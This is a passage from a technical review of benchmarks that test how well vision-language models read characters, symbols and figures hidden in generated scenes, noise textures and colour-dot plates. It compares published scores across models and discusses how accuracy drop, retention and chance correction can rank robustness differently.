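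Another benchmark, HatefulIllusion, allows a rough comparison between vision-language models and programs built for image moderation. Its generated scenes hide hate slang, hate symbols or harmless digits at different levels of visibility. In earlier tests that Chen and Soydaner summarise, nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, got at most 10.2% of the hateful images right, even when the prompt told them about the illusions. Six moderation programs reached at most 24.5%.

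Chen and Soydaner's template system scored 93.2% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless pictures. Guessing would score 50%, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 10.2%. The system also needs a library of known words and symbols, and its accuracy drops on new families of symbols. Most of the hateful images it missed contained symbols, especially faint ones. In one case it matched a barely visible symbol to the template of a digit and classified the picture as harmless.

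*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies et al., 2024) tested general-purpose models on hidden shapes before these benchmarks appeared. Its benchmark, IllusionBench, consists of three datasets. As in HC-Bench, a diffusion model with ControlNet combines the mask of a shape with a scene description. The paper's slides give "medieval village" and "sand dune" as examples of scenes. The tested model has to name the shape and ignore the scene.

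According to Hemmat's summary, people were close to perfect, while the best models stayed below 40% without example images in the prompt. The models included versions of GPT-4, Gemini and LLaVA. The large difference between 40% and HC-Bench's 5.36% does not mean that models got worse between 2024 and 2025, because the two benchmarks hide different things, and the strength of the mask and the number of possible answers can both change a score a lot. On both benchmarks, models do badly at a task that people find easy.

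Another benchmark is also called IllusionBench, which causes some confusion. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,051 images with 5,548 questions about whether an illusion is present, what causes it and what the picture really contains. It emphasizes illusions captured in real scenes, where the arrangement of real things gives a false impression. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a word that a scene spells out. The same group has also published under the plain title *IllusionBench*, so the authors' names are the quickest way to tell which benchmark a citation refers to.

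### Coloured dots without a scene

Ishihara plates, which test colour vision, show a field of dots in which some dots of a different colour form a number. They are a borderline case for this section. As in semantic camouflage, the figure exists only in the arrangement of many small parts. But a field of dots is not a scene, so the model has no scene to describe instead of the number. The field resembles a noise background, except that the number is distinguished mostly by colour.

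Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChromouVQA*, made 70,200 pictures of this kind from 17,100 black-and-white silhouettes. They filled the pictures with polygons, crosses and stars as well as dots. The nine tasks include recognising text, a three-digit number or one of 134 animals, counting shapes, solving a sum, and saying which quarter of the picture contains the largest shape. Ten people answered questions about the same test images.

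The table shows the percentage of correct answers for clean silhouettes, for two of the nine tasks, and on average across all nine. The average excludes the clean silhouettes.

| Reader | Clean silhouettes | Recognising the figure | Finding the largest shape | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 89.7 | 100 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 19.0 | 53.9 | 20.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.8 | 6.9 | 68.7 | 18.6 |
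| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of the general-purpose models, but its accuracy still fell by 57 points from its score on clean silhouettes. The models also had trouble with the clean silhouettes, so part of their failure on the coloured versions comes from ordinary difficulty in naming shapes. That difficulty explains little of Claude Sonnet 4's failure, because it answered 86.7% of the silhouette questions correctly but recognised only 1.7% of the figures when they were made of coloured pieces.

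The average doesn't show how uneven the tasks are. In two of the nine, the answer is one of four quarters of the picture, so blind guessing scores 25% on each. Those two tasks alone would give a guesser an average of 5.6% over all nine, barely below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 6.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL2.5-8B could hardly recognise any figures, but they found the largest shape far more often than chance, so some information about the colours must have reached their answers. A plausible reason is that the largest shape has the most dots in the figure's colours, so a model can find the right quarter from the amount of colour without making out an outline. Recognising a number or an animal requires the outline. Claude Sonnet 4 also counted the shapes correctly in 52.8% of cases, which fits the idea that it registered separate patches of colour but not their form.

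Models also fail on ChromouVQA, where each picture contains only a figure and its background, and people still recognise about nine figures in ten. This weakens the explanation that models fail on HC-Bench and CamHarmTI because they describe the convincing scene and overlook the word, though a scene may well make the task harder. Zhang, He and colleagues also report lower accuracy with palettes taken from real Ishihara plates, which have three or four colours each for the figure and the background. Accuracy was lowest when the filling shapes were crosses, which they attribute to the crosses' broken-up geometry.

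## Noise and scene backgrounds compared on the same characters

Vision-language models miss most hidden characters, whether the background is noise or a scene. On IlluChar, a test set that Tu and colleagues published in March 2026, six models from 2025 read 87.5 to 97.7% of characters printed on white. They read 1.2 to 28.5% of characters in noise backgrounds and 3.3 to 5.2% in generated scenes, while people read about 99% of the characters in both.

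HC-Bench, CamHarmTI and ChromouVQA hide different things, so comparing their scores cannot show how much harder a scene makes the task. In a pilot test with similar scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B named 34.0% of hidden animals but only 4.8% of hidden characters. For IlluChar, Tu and colleagues therefore used the same list of characters for every background.

### How Tu and colleagues built and scored the test

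The list has 10 digits, 52 upper-case and lower-case letters and 170 common Chinese characters, half of which have at least 13 strokes. The clean images show the characters in black on white. For the noise backgrounds, a program builds the character into each of the five textures described earlier. For the scenes, Stable Diffusion with ControlNet builds it into traditional Chinese architecture, a cyberpunk city or a winter valley.

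Every image is 1000 pixels wide, so longer strings have smaller characters. Large characters measure at least 600 pixels, and one usually fills the image by itself. Medium characters measure 200 to 500 pixels, as in the word "you". Small characters measure at most 150 pixels, as in "24681357".

There are 512 clean images (232 large, 140 medium and 140 small). Each noise texture has a version of all 512, which makes 2,560 noise images. There are only 1,053 scene images, although three full sets would contain 1,536. Tu and colleagues discarded scenes in which the generator had destroyed the character, but they report that these were 5.5% of samples, which is too few to explain the whole shortfall. Only 75 of the remaining scenes have small characters.

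The gaps affect the averages, because large characters make up 66% of the scenes but 45% of the noise images. They also affect the human score, because people saw only scenes that had passed a legibility check.

Each model received one image and the sentence "There is a [hidden_type] in the image, what is it ?", with the type of character filled in. A program marked an answer wrong if it did not contain the correct string, and right if it contained a correct string of three or more characters that was unlikely to appear by accident. GPT-4o judged the remaining answers and accepted only exact matches. Tu and colleagues checked 1,000 verdicts by hand and found five errors.

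The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the models in order of their scores on white.

| Reader | On white | On noise | In scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

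Tu and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the models to imagine squinting at the picture or standing far away from it. This changed no model's average on noise or scene backgrounds by more than 1.8 points. The models are therefore unlikely to have failed for lack of this hint, though imagining a blurred picture does not change the image they receive.

### Large characters are harder than small ones

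Five of the six models did worse on scene backgrounds than on noise, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on scenes. The difference varies with size.

| Reader | Noise: large | medium | small | Scenes: large | medium | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.9 | 16.4 | 55.4 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | 1.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
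| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 17.1 | 74.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6 | 11.4 | 48.7 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 9.3 |

With large characters, all six models scored a little higher in scenes than on noise. The overall advantage of noise comes from the medium and small characters, mostly the small ones. GLM-4.5V read 75.7% of small strings on noise and 13.3% in scenes.

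The different mix of sizes in the two sets explains very little of the gap between scenes and noise. If the scenes had the same mix as the noise images, GLM-4.5V's average in scenes would rise from 4.9% to 6.9%, still far below its 28.5% on noise.

GLM-4.5V read only 1.3% of large characters on noise, a lower rate than for small ones, even though a large character is a single symbol and a small one belongs to a string that the model must read entirely correctly. This may be because a small character covers fewer patches. In Qwen3-VL, a 150-pixel digit is about nine patches tall, while a 600-pixel character is more than 37 patches tall.

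However, the large items and small strings also differ in content. The 232 large items match the complete list of digits, letters and Chinese characters, so about 73% of them are probably Chinese. In the pilot test, models read almost none of the Chinese characters hidden in scenes. Large items were harder for some models even on a white background, where GPT-5.2 read 77.2% of them but 98.6% of the small strings.

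Qwen3-VL-235B read 95.3% of large characters and 99.3% of small strings on a white background, a gap of four points. On noise the gap was more than 54 points, so the difference in difficulty on white cannot explain most of it. Noise might still reduce accuracy more for a character with 13 strokes than for a digit. Measuring the effect of size alone would require showing the same digit at 100 pixels and at 600.

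Claude Sonnet 4.5 is again the exception, reading two of the 700 small strings (0.3%) on noise, compared with 97.9% of them on white. Tu and colleagues do not explain this. They also score "I see no character" the same as a wrong character, so the published figures do not show whether Claude reported no character or guessed wrongly.

In a separate check, Tu and colleagues placed the same 100 randomly chosen hidden characters on all eight backgrounds. No model read more than 9% of them on any background, which suggests that most of the characters were large. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.8% over the five noise textures and 4.0% over the three scenes. Scores differed more between individual scenes, with models reading 5 to 9% of the characters in the winter valley but at most 4% in the city or the Chinese architecture.

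### Accuracy drop and retention

IlluChar is a good example of how two reasonable measures can disagree about which model is more robust. The accuracy drop subtracts, and retention divides:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images

retention = accuracy on altered images ÷ clean accuracy

With scene backgrounds, GLM-4.5V's accuracy fell 90.4 points, from 95.3% to 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 84.0 points, from 87.5% to 3.5%. Claude looks more robust when measured by points lost, but GLM-4.5V retained a larger share of its clean accuracy, 5.1% compared with Claude's 4.0%.

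| Model | Drop in scenes (points) | Retention in scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.3 | 4.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 90.4 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.0 | 4.0 |

The models are in the same order as in the first table, from highest to lowest accuracy on clean characters, and the drop shrinks with every row. When every model's accuracy falls to near zero, the drop nearly equals clean accuracy, so the model with the lowest clean accuracy gets the best result on this measure, the smallest drop.

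Retention does not favor models with low clean accuracy in this way, so it is the better of the two measures here. On scene backgrounds, however, the difference between these two models is too small to show which is more robust. The published percentages imply that GLM-4.5V read 52 of the 1,053 scene images correctly and Claude read 37, and chance could easily produce a difference of 15. On noise, both measures give the same ranking for these two models because their scores are further apart. GLM-4.5V retained 29.9% of its clean accuracy and Claude retained 1.4%.

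### Correcting for lucky guesses

Retention also gives a model credit for answers that it could have guessed. A corrected version subtracts the chance level from both scores:

chance-corrected retention = (altered accuracy − chance level) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance level)

A value of 1 means the alteration did not reduce the model's performance, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing. Small negative values can occur by chance.

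The correction matters most when a test offers a short list of answers. *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the sets of hidden digits, clothing and animals mentioned earlier. Its list of answers contains the ten hidden items plus "No illusion", so the chance level is 9.1% rather than 10%.

LLaVA-1.5-7B named 55.46% of the plain digits and 9.02% of the hidden ones. Its corrected retention is zero, so its plain retention of 16.3% overstates how much ability it kept. The paper's precision and recall figures can only be explained by LLaVA giving the same answer to every altered picture. It was right on every picture in one class and wrong on every picture in the other ten.

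The correction is smaller but still matters for a model that recognized some of the digits. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision fell from 89.36% to 21.82% on the same digits, a retention of 24.4% before the correction and 15.9% after it.

Neither version works if the model cannot do the task on clean images. Kosmos-2, an older model, was guessing both times. It correctly named 6.22% of the plain digits and 8.94% of the hidden ones, which gives it a retention of 144%.

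Guessing raises scores very little on IlluChar. With large characters, a model that always answered "5" for digits, "A" for letters and the same Chinese character for Chinese characters would get one of each type right, or 3 out of 232 (1.3%). The chance of guessing a whole word or a string of eight digits is practically zero. Retention in scenes, corrected for guessing, is therefore about 4% for GLM-4.5V and 3% for Claude, and the order stays the same.

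That 1.3% still matters for the large characters on noise, where GLM-4.5V scored exactly 1.3% and four other models came within a point of it. Only GPT-5.2 stands out a little, at 3.1%. The results show a floor effect, meaning that scores are so close to the lowest possible value that real differences between models or conditions disappear. Two models could differ a lot in how close they come to recognising a character and still both score about 1%.

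For the same reason, the slightly higher scores for large characters in scenes do not establish that scenes are easier. To compare the two backgrounds at that size, researchers would need to make the characters more visible, for example by increasing the difference between the textures inside and outside them, until at least some models scored well above the floor.

People, by contrast, scored so close to 100% on IlluChar that the test cannot show which background is harder for them. The one-second test would have been more informative, but Tu and colleagues report only its overall accuracy, not separate figures for noise and scenes.

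### Pictures with nothing in them

A model that always claims to see something will sometimes be right, so a test needs images with nothing hidden in them to measure how often the model reports content that isn't there.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) showed how badly models can do on such images. Ullman altered ten classic illusions to remove the effect. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the two lines really do differ in length, and an ordinary duck replaces the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. He calls these pictures "illusion-illusions". He also made a simple control for nearly every illusion, to check that a model could compare two lines or recognise a duck at all.

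Eight models answered questions such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions, but they also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", these three models reported all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions as illusions, and they did worse on the simple controls too. The other five models scored poorly throughout, close to what a model would get by repeating one answer.

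Ullman suspects that the models match a picture to similar ones from their training. That explanation applies less to IlluChar, whose scenes are new. The effect of the question's wording is more worrying, because IlluChar's question also includes the statement that the image contains something.

IlluChar has no images without a hidden character, so it cannot show how often the six models tested on it would report one that isn't there. This barely affects the published accuracies, because an invented character would be correct at most about once in a hundred tries. But anyone who wants to screen pictures with a model needs to know this rate, because a model that finds every hidden word is useless for screening if it also reports one in every ordinary photograph.

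False reports matter much more when the question gives away the answer, as the hints in HC-Bench do. Chen and Soydaner report that Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 17.0% to 98.2% on HC-Bench when it was given seven processed versions of each image. They counted an image as correct if any of the seven led to a valid answer. A model that said "yes" to a hint at random half the time would be counted correct on 99% of the images. Qwen2-VL-2B may well have seen more in the processed versions, but without tests on images with no hidden content, we can't tell how much of the 98.2% reflects actual recognition.

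Among the benchmarks for hidden patterns, Illusory VQA has the right control for testing whether a model sees a pattern where there is none. Rostamkhani and colleagues included about as many "No illusion" pictures as pictures in each other class, and they told the model in the prompt that there "might be an illusion of something in the image or not". HatefulIllusion comes close with its harmless digits, but these only test whether a system mistakes a harmless pattern for a hateful one.

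Even this partial control changes the results. Some of the simple image filters that Chen and Soydaner tried increased detection of hateful content compared with the unprocessed image, but they also caused false alarms. None of them got much beyond 60% balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. A test with only hateful pictures would have missed the false alarms and made those filters look much better.

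More recent models still report things that are not there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models on pictures with an essential part edited out, asking whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "not visible" in 44.1% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 75.4%. All three had recognised at least 93% of the parts in the original pictures. Viewers would expect to find the missing parts, so the error rates probably do not apply directly to hidden characters. They are still high enough that a new benchmark should measure false reports rather than assume they are rare.

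### Matching the clean images and the people

A valid test also needs a clean version of every item. Claude missed a quarter of IlluChar's large characters even on a white background, so without the clean versions a reader might wrongly blame the scene backgrounds for every large character it missed.

The clean and altered averages should cover the same items, but the published ones don't quite. Large characters make up 45% of the clean images and 66% of the scenes, and Claude was less accurate on large characters when the background was white. If the clean images had the same mix of sizes as the scenes, Claude's clean accuracy would be about 83% instead of 87.5%, and its drop would be 79 points instead of 84. GLM-4.5V's figures would hardly change. Comparing each altered image with its own clean version would avoid the problem.

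Illusory VQA has a more extreme mismatch in coverage. GPT-4o's score of 89.88% on plain digits covers only 22.27% of the images, while its score of 37.47% on hidden digits covers 99.84%. If GPT-4o mostly answered the easy clean images, the true drop is smaller than the 52.41-point difference between these scores.

Human scores depend just as much on the conditions. On IlluChar, people scored 99% without a time limit and 60% when they had one second. The untimed score shows that the characters can be found, while the one-second score is closer to what a model can do with a single view. Even the one-second score is more than twice the best model's average on noise.

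How researchers select images matters too. Illusory VQA has a similarly named set, IllusionChar, which hides strings of three to five characters in scenes. Three people tested on a tenth of the set got roughly a third of the strings wrong, although they misread only about 13% of the characters. So people are not always near-perfect at reading text hidden in a scene. They probably scored higher on IlluChar partly because illegible images were removed from it.

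Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to study patterns that people can see. But the measured gap between people and models then applies only to legible pictures, and the result overstates how well people would do on all the pictures the generator produced.

### Evidence from models released in 2026

IlluChar tested six models, the newest of which is GPT-5.2, and developers have since replaced most of them. The examples by Peng and colleagues described earlier show that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still miss some strings that people can read. However, those examples do not include scores for the same characters on white, on noise and in scenes, which IlluChar provides for the older models.

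In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2026 on a different problem. They collected 650 photographs of real scenes that mislead people, for example through perspective, shadows or an object that happens to resemble something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.39% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 59.22% and the largest Qwen3.5 model 57.28%. Many of the questions ask what a picture really shows or why it is misleading, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model would find a letter in a winter valley.

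Two informal demonstrations of hidden text from July 2026 both come from the maker of the fonts. Mixfont's *Ghost Font* writes a message in moving dots and adds a visible message as a decoy. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra read the decoy but missed the real message until the tester told them which technique to look for. NDTV's *This 'Ghost Font' Can Only Be Read by Humans* explains that the real message disappears when the animation stops. Because a single frame contains no letters, the demonstration tests the perception of motion.

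Mixfont's *Decoy Font* works in a still image and is closer to IlluChar. It draws the thin outline of one letter over the blurred shape of another, so a reader sees one message close up and another from across the room. Mixfont claims that models such as ChatGPT read only the outlined letters, but gives no model version or score.

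## Accuracy on altered images as the language model grows

In the tests published so far, a larger language model hardly helps with hidden content. On IlluChar, Qwen3-VL-8B read 16.7% of the characters on noise and 3.8% of those in scenes. Qwen3-VL-235B, which has almost thirty times as many parameters, read 20.0% and 4.4%. Size makes more difference with stylised illusions, though the largest models still do far worse than people.

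These comparisons are only valid within a model family. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli concluded from their captioning test that larger models such as LLaVA capture meaning well but do not always beat smaller ones. But LLaVA, BLIP-2 and SmolVLM also differ in vision encoder, training data and caption style, so the test cannot isolate the effect of size. The paper also lists LLaVA as 3B in the text but 34B in the results table.

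### Hidden words, objects and characters

Three benchmarks of hidden content tested a small and a large model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark and family | Images | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC-Bench, Qwen2-VL 7B and 72B | Hidden text | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| | Hidden objects | 3.57 | 1.78 |
| CamHarmTI, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B | Plain print | 100.0 | 100.0 |
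| | Words made of objects | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| | Words made by the scene | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Words made by darkening | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| CamHarmTI, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | Plain print | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| | Words made of objects | 54.1 | 69.8 |
| | Words made by the scene | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| | Words made by darkening | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| IlluChar, Qwen3-VL 8B and 235B | Characters on white | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| | Characters on noise | 16.7 | 20.0 |
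| | Characters in scenes | 3.8 | 4.4 |

On HC-Bench, the two models tied on hidden text, and the smaller one found one more object out of 56. Li and colleagues also tried a hint that named the answer, an instruction to adjust contrast and zoom, and worked examples. The two sizes never differed by more than one image of either type. A test this small could miss a real difference of several points. (The model's own report, *Qwen2-VL* (2024), lists the smaller version as 8B, although its released name says 7B.)

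Accuracy on CamHarmTI is just as close to zero when parts of the scene form the words. The published percentages are consistent with two correct readings out of 389 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two out of 354 for the 72B model. With three worked examples in the prompt, which a large language model should be good at using, the 72B model still scored 0.57%, again consistent with two correct readings.

On CamHarmTI, LLaVA-1.5-13B read 15.7 points more of the words made of objects than the 7B model did. Li and colleagues write that larger models show no clear improvement on CamHarmTI, which is true of the words made by the scene. The 13B model was only about one point better on plain print, so ordinary reading ability does not explain its gain on words made of objects. The two models were tested on separately filtered sets of 194 and 285 posts, which may have differed in difficulty, but chance alone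 is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The larger language model seems to have helped with letters that had visible edges. For Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding gain of 3.3 points is small enough to be chance.

IlluChar is the best of the three for comparing model sizes because it tested both models on the same thousands of images. On noise, the 3.3-point difference is about 84 images out of 2,560, more than chance would usually produce. Roughly 47 of the extra 84 images contained small strings, 35 medium ones and only three or four large characters. In scenes, the larger model read about 46 images out of 1,053 and the smaller one about 40, a gap too small to be evidence of a difference.

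The larger model also has both the larger accuracy drop and the higher retention:

| Qwen3-VL | Drop on noise (points) | Retention on noise (%) | Drop in scenes (points) | Retention in scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 76.5 | 17.9 | 89.4 | 4.1 |
| 235B | 77.7 | 20.5 | 93.3 | 4.5 |

The two measures disagree because the drop depends on gains in points, while retention depends on proportional gains. The larger model gained 4.5 points on white (93.2% to 97.7%) and 3.3 on noise (16.7% to 20.0%), so its drop is larger. Its retention is also higher, because its score rose by a fifth on noise and a twentieth on white. A paper could therefore use the same four numbers to report that the larger model is less robust or more robust. The plainest description is that it reads slightly more characters on both backgrounds.

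"Thirty times larger" also overstates the difference in computation, because Qwen3-VL-235B uses 22 billion parameters for each token, less than three times as many as the 8B model. IlluChar therefore shows little benefit from a much larger total number of parameters, but it did not test a model that uses thirty times as many for each token.

### The Perceptual Observatory

Anvekar and colleagues designed the Perceptual Observatory, published in December 2025, partly to test whether a larger language model improves perception. It covers the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 model families.

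The benchmark starts from 1,000 photographs of celebrities and 1,000 images of single words. The words have two to ten letters and vary in font, position and rotation. Each image has 15 versions with pixel-level alterations and 15 versions as stylised illusions, which makes 62,000 images including the originals. Most of the pixel alterations are moderate. They include Gaussian noise with σ between 0.05 and 0.10, JPEG compression at quality 20 to 50, several kinds of blur and small shifts of colour.

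For the stylised illusions, Stable Diffusion with ControlNet redraws each image from a description that combines a scene, a style such as origami or pixel art, and a kind of lighting. The control weight is 1.2 for words and 3.0 for faces.

The models had three tasks:

- **Image matching** is the four-candidate task described earlier. Two of the wrong candidates are close to the right one, such as a similar face or a word that differs by one letter. The last comes from the other dataset, so it is a word among faces or a face among words.
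- In the **grid pointing game**, the model sees an altered image and a two-by-two collage, and names the cell that contains the original. Each original appears once in every cell.
- In **attribute localisation**, the model draws boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, or around a word.

Guessing scores 25% on the first two tasks. A model that only rules out the candidate from the other dataset and guesses among the remaining three would average 33%, so a score in the low thirties does not show that it recognised anyone.

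The first table gives accuracy on faces, in percent. It leaves out the versions of InternVL3.5 that write out their reasoning first.

| Reader | Matching: originals | pixel alterations | illusions | Pointing: originals | pixel alterations | illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 33.66 | 29.57 | 22.57 | 25.00 | 24.95 | 24.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.21 | 80.52 | 10.00 | 64.75 | 65.66 | 29.81 |
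| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.48 | 65.10 | 31.61 | 98.25 | 98.66 | 48.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.75 | 30.09 | 25.67 | 45.00 | 47.10 | 28.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.44 | 67.98 | 32.34 | 84.75 | 84.44 | 40.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.21 | 84.35 | 43.16 | 71.50 | 68.63 | 31.40 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 18.81 | 23.56 | 26.86 | 81.75 | 79.71 | 36.56 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 27.72 | 40.66 | 26.66 | 98.50 | 97.91 | 47.08 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 89.11 | 100 | 100 | 87.55 |

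The results for words follow the same pattern.

| Reader | Matching: originals | illusions | Pointing: originals | illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 21.00 | 24.66 | 25.75 | 25.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.00 | 19.33 | 43.75 | 36.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 56.00 | 36.80 | 87.75 | 47.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.00 | 29.20 | 46.25 | 29.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.00 | 30.53 | 64.50 | 40.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.00 | 32.13 | 69.00 | 38.46 |
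| InternVL3.5 8B | 13.00 | 26.20 | 47.00 | 27.31 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 34.00 | 26.73 | 71.25 | 43.55 |
| People | 100 | 83.86 | 100 | 79.98 |

Pixel alterations reduced accuracy very little. The largest loss for any of these eight models on any task was 4.1 points, and some models did better on altered images than on originals. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, gained 13.6 points in face matching. Such gains may be partly due to chance, because the matching scores on originals are consistent with a test of only 101 faces and 100 words rather than 1,000 of each. A score near 50% on 101 faces has a standard error of about five points.

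Stylised illusions reduced accuracy far more. Gemma 3 27B matched 96% of the original words but only 32.13% of the restyled ones, about what it would get by ruling out the face and guessing among the other candidates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 78.21% to 10.00% on faces, well below chance, so it must have favoured the wrong candidates or failed to give valid answers. If the look-alike candidates were ordinary photographs, the model may have chosen them because they resembled the original in style.

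Accuracy on illusions does not rise steadily with size, although the largest model in a family beat the smallest in 11 of the 12 illusion comparisons in these two tables. In face matching, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 22.57% to 10.00% and then rose to 31.61% as the model grew. In face pointing, Gemma 3's score rose from 28.85% to 40.03% and then fell to 31.40%. Qwen2.5-VL improved with each increase in size in the pointing game, on both faces and words.

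These gains are much smaller than the gains on originals. Anvekar and colleagues propose measuring the average gain per doubling of parameters:

gain per doubling = (score of larger model − score of smaller model) ÷ log₂(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Gemma 3 doubles in size 2.75 times between 4B and 27B. In matching, it gained 19 points per doubling on original faces and 6 on restyled ones. With words, it gained 26 points per doubling on originals and only 1 on illusions.

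The paper's text gives human accuracy as above 95% in every condition, but its results table lists 79.98% to 89.11% for restyled images in these two tasks. The human figures come from two annotators who each judged 100 samples per dataset. People still clearly outperform the models, although the illusions cause them some trouble.

### Whether Gemma 3 12B is more brittle than 4B

Anvekar and colleagues describe Gemma 3 12B as "more brittle" than the smaller 4B version, measuring robustness by how much accuracy drops from original images to illusions. In face matching, the 12B model's accuracy fell 23 points, from 55.44% to 32.34%, while the 4B model's rose slightly, from 24.75% to 25.67%.

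The 4B model scored 24.75%, which is chance on a question with four options and fits 25 correct answers out of 101. It did no better on original words, at 23%. A model that guesses on clean images will also guess on altered ones, so judging it by the drop in accuracy makes it look perfectly robust. Chance-corrected retention does not solve this problem either.

The comparison is fairer in the pointing game because the 4B model found 45% of the original faces and 46.25% of the original words. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model size kept on the illusions.

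| Gemma 3 | Faces: drop (points) | chance-corrected retention (%) | Words: drop (points) | chance-corrected retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.2 | 19 | 16.7 | 21 |
| 12B | 44.7 | 25 | 23.8 | 40 |
| 27B | 40.1 | 14 | 30.5 | 31 |

The 12B model lost more points, but it is better at the task and so had more points to lose. The claim does not hold up, because the 12B model kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy and got more of the restyled images right with both faces and words.

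The same problem affects the smallest Qwen model. Its face-pointing scores were 25.00%, 24.95% and 24.98%, almost exactly what a model would get by naming the same cell every time. It probably never did the task, even though the lack of a drop in accuracy makes it look completely robust.

The 27B model is a better example of a reversal, since it did worse than the 12B model on restyled faces in the pointing game. But it also did worse on the original faces (71.50% compared with 84.75%), so the illusions did not cause the whole reversal.

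Larger models sometimes do worse on ordinary images too. Saxena and colleagues compared 19 models on unaltered benchmarks and looked for types of question on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. They counted a case if there were at least 20 questions and the smaller model got at least five more right. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84.0%, 24 points more than the 30B-A3B model and 22 more than the 32B model.

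Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance, since only 133 were significant at the 5% level, even without correction for the thousands of comparisons. However, 13 types of question showed a reversal in at least three of the four families, which is harder to attribute to chance. A reversal on altered images is therefore informative only if the same models do not show it on the clean versions.

### Boxes that a model could copy

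Accuracy fell most sharply with model size on the third task in the Perceptual Observatory. In the guided version of this task, the prompt includes the original image and the coordinates of every box in it, and the model must give the boxes for an altered version of the image.

The score is the average intersection over union between the model's boxes and the true ones. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so 100% means the boxes match exactly.

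| Reader | Faces: originals | illusions | Words: originals | illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 90.57 | 85.33 | 97.54 | 95.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 99.65 | 16.52 | 99.99 | 54.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 99.99 | 39.65 | 98.64 | 50.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.83 | 61.92 | 99.99 | 99.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.54 | 51.86 | 99.99 | 99.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.58 | 25.86 | 99.99 | 80.27 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 99.99 | 66.84 | 99.99 | 99.64 |
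| InternVL3.5 14B | 49.41 | 52.34 | 98.61 | 95.42 |
| People | 95.66 | 81.88 | 99.99 | 99.99 |

All three sizes of Gemma 3 scored above 99% on original faces, but on illusions the score fell from 61.92% for the 4B model to 25.86% for the 27B model. Anvekar and colleagues take such results as evidence that a larger language model can hinder visual understanding when an image's style changes.

A simpler explanation is that a model could copy the box coordinates from the prompt without using the second image. The illusions keep the layout of the original, so the correct boxes for the altered face are in about the same places as the boxes in the prompt, and copying them could give a nearly perfect score. Anvekar and colleagues did not test for this, and what follows is inference.

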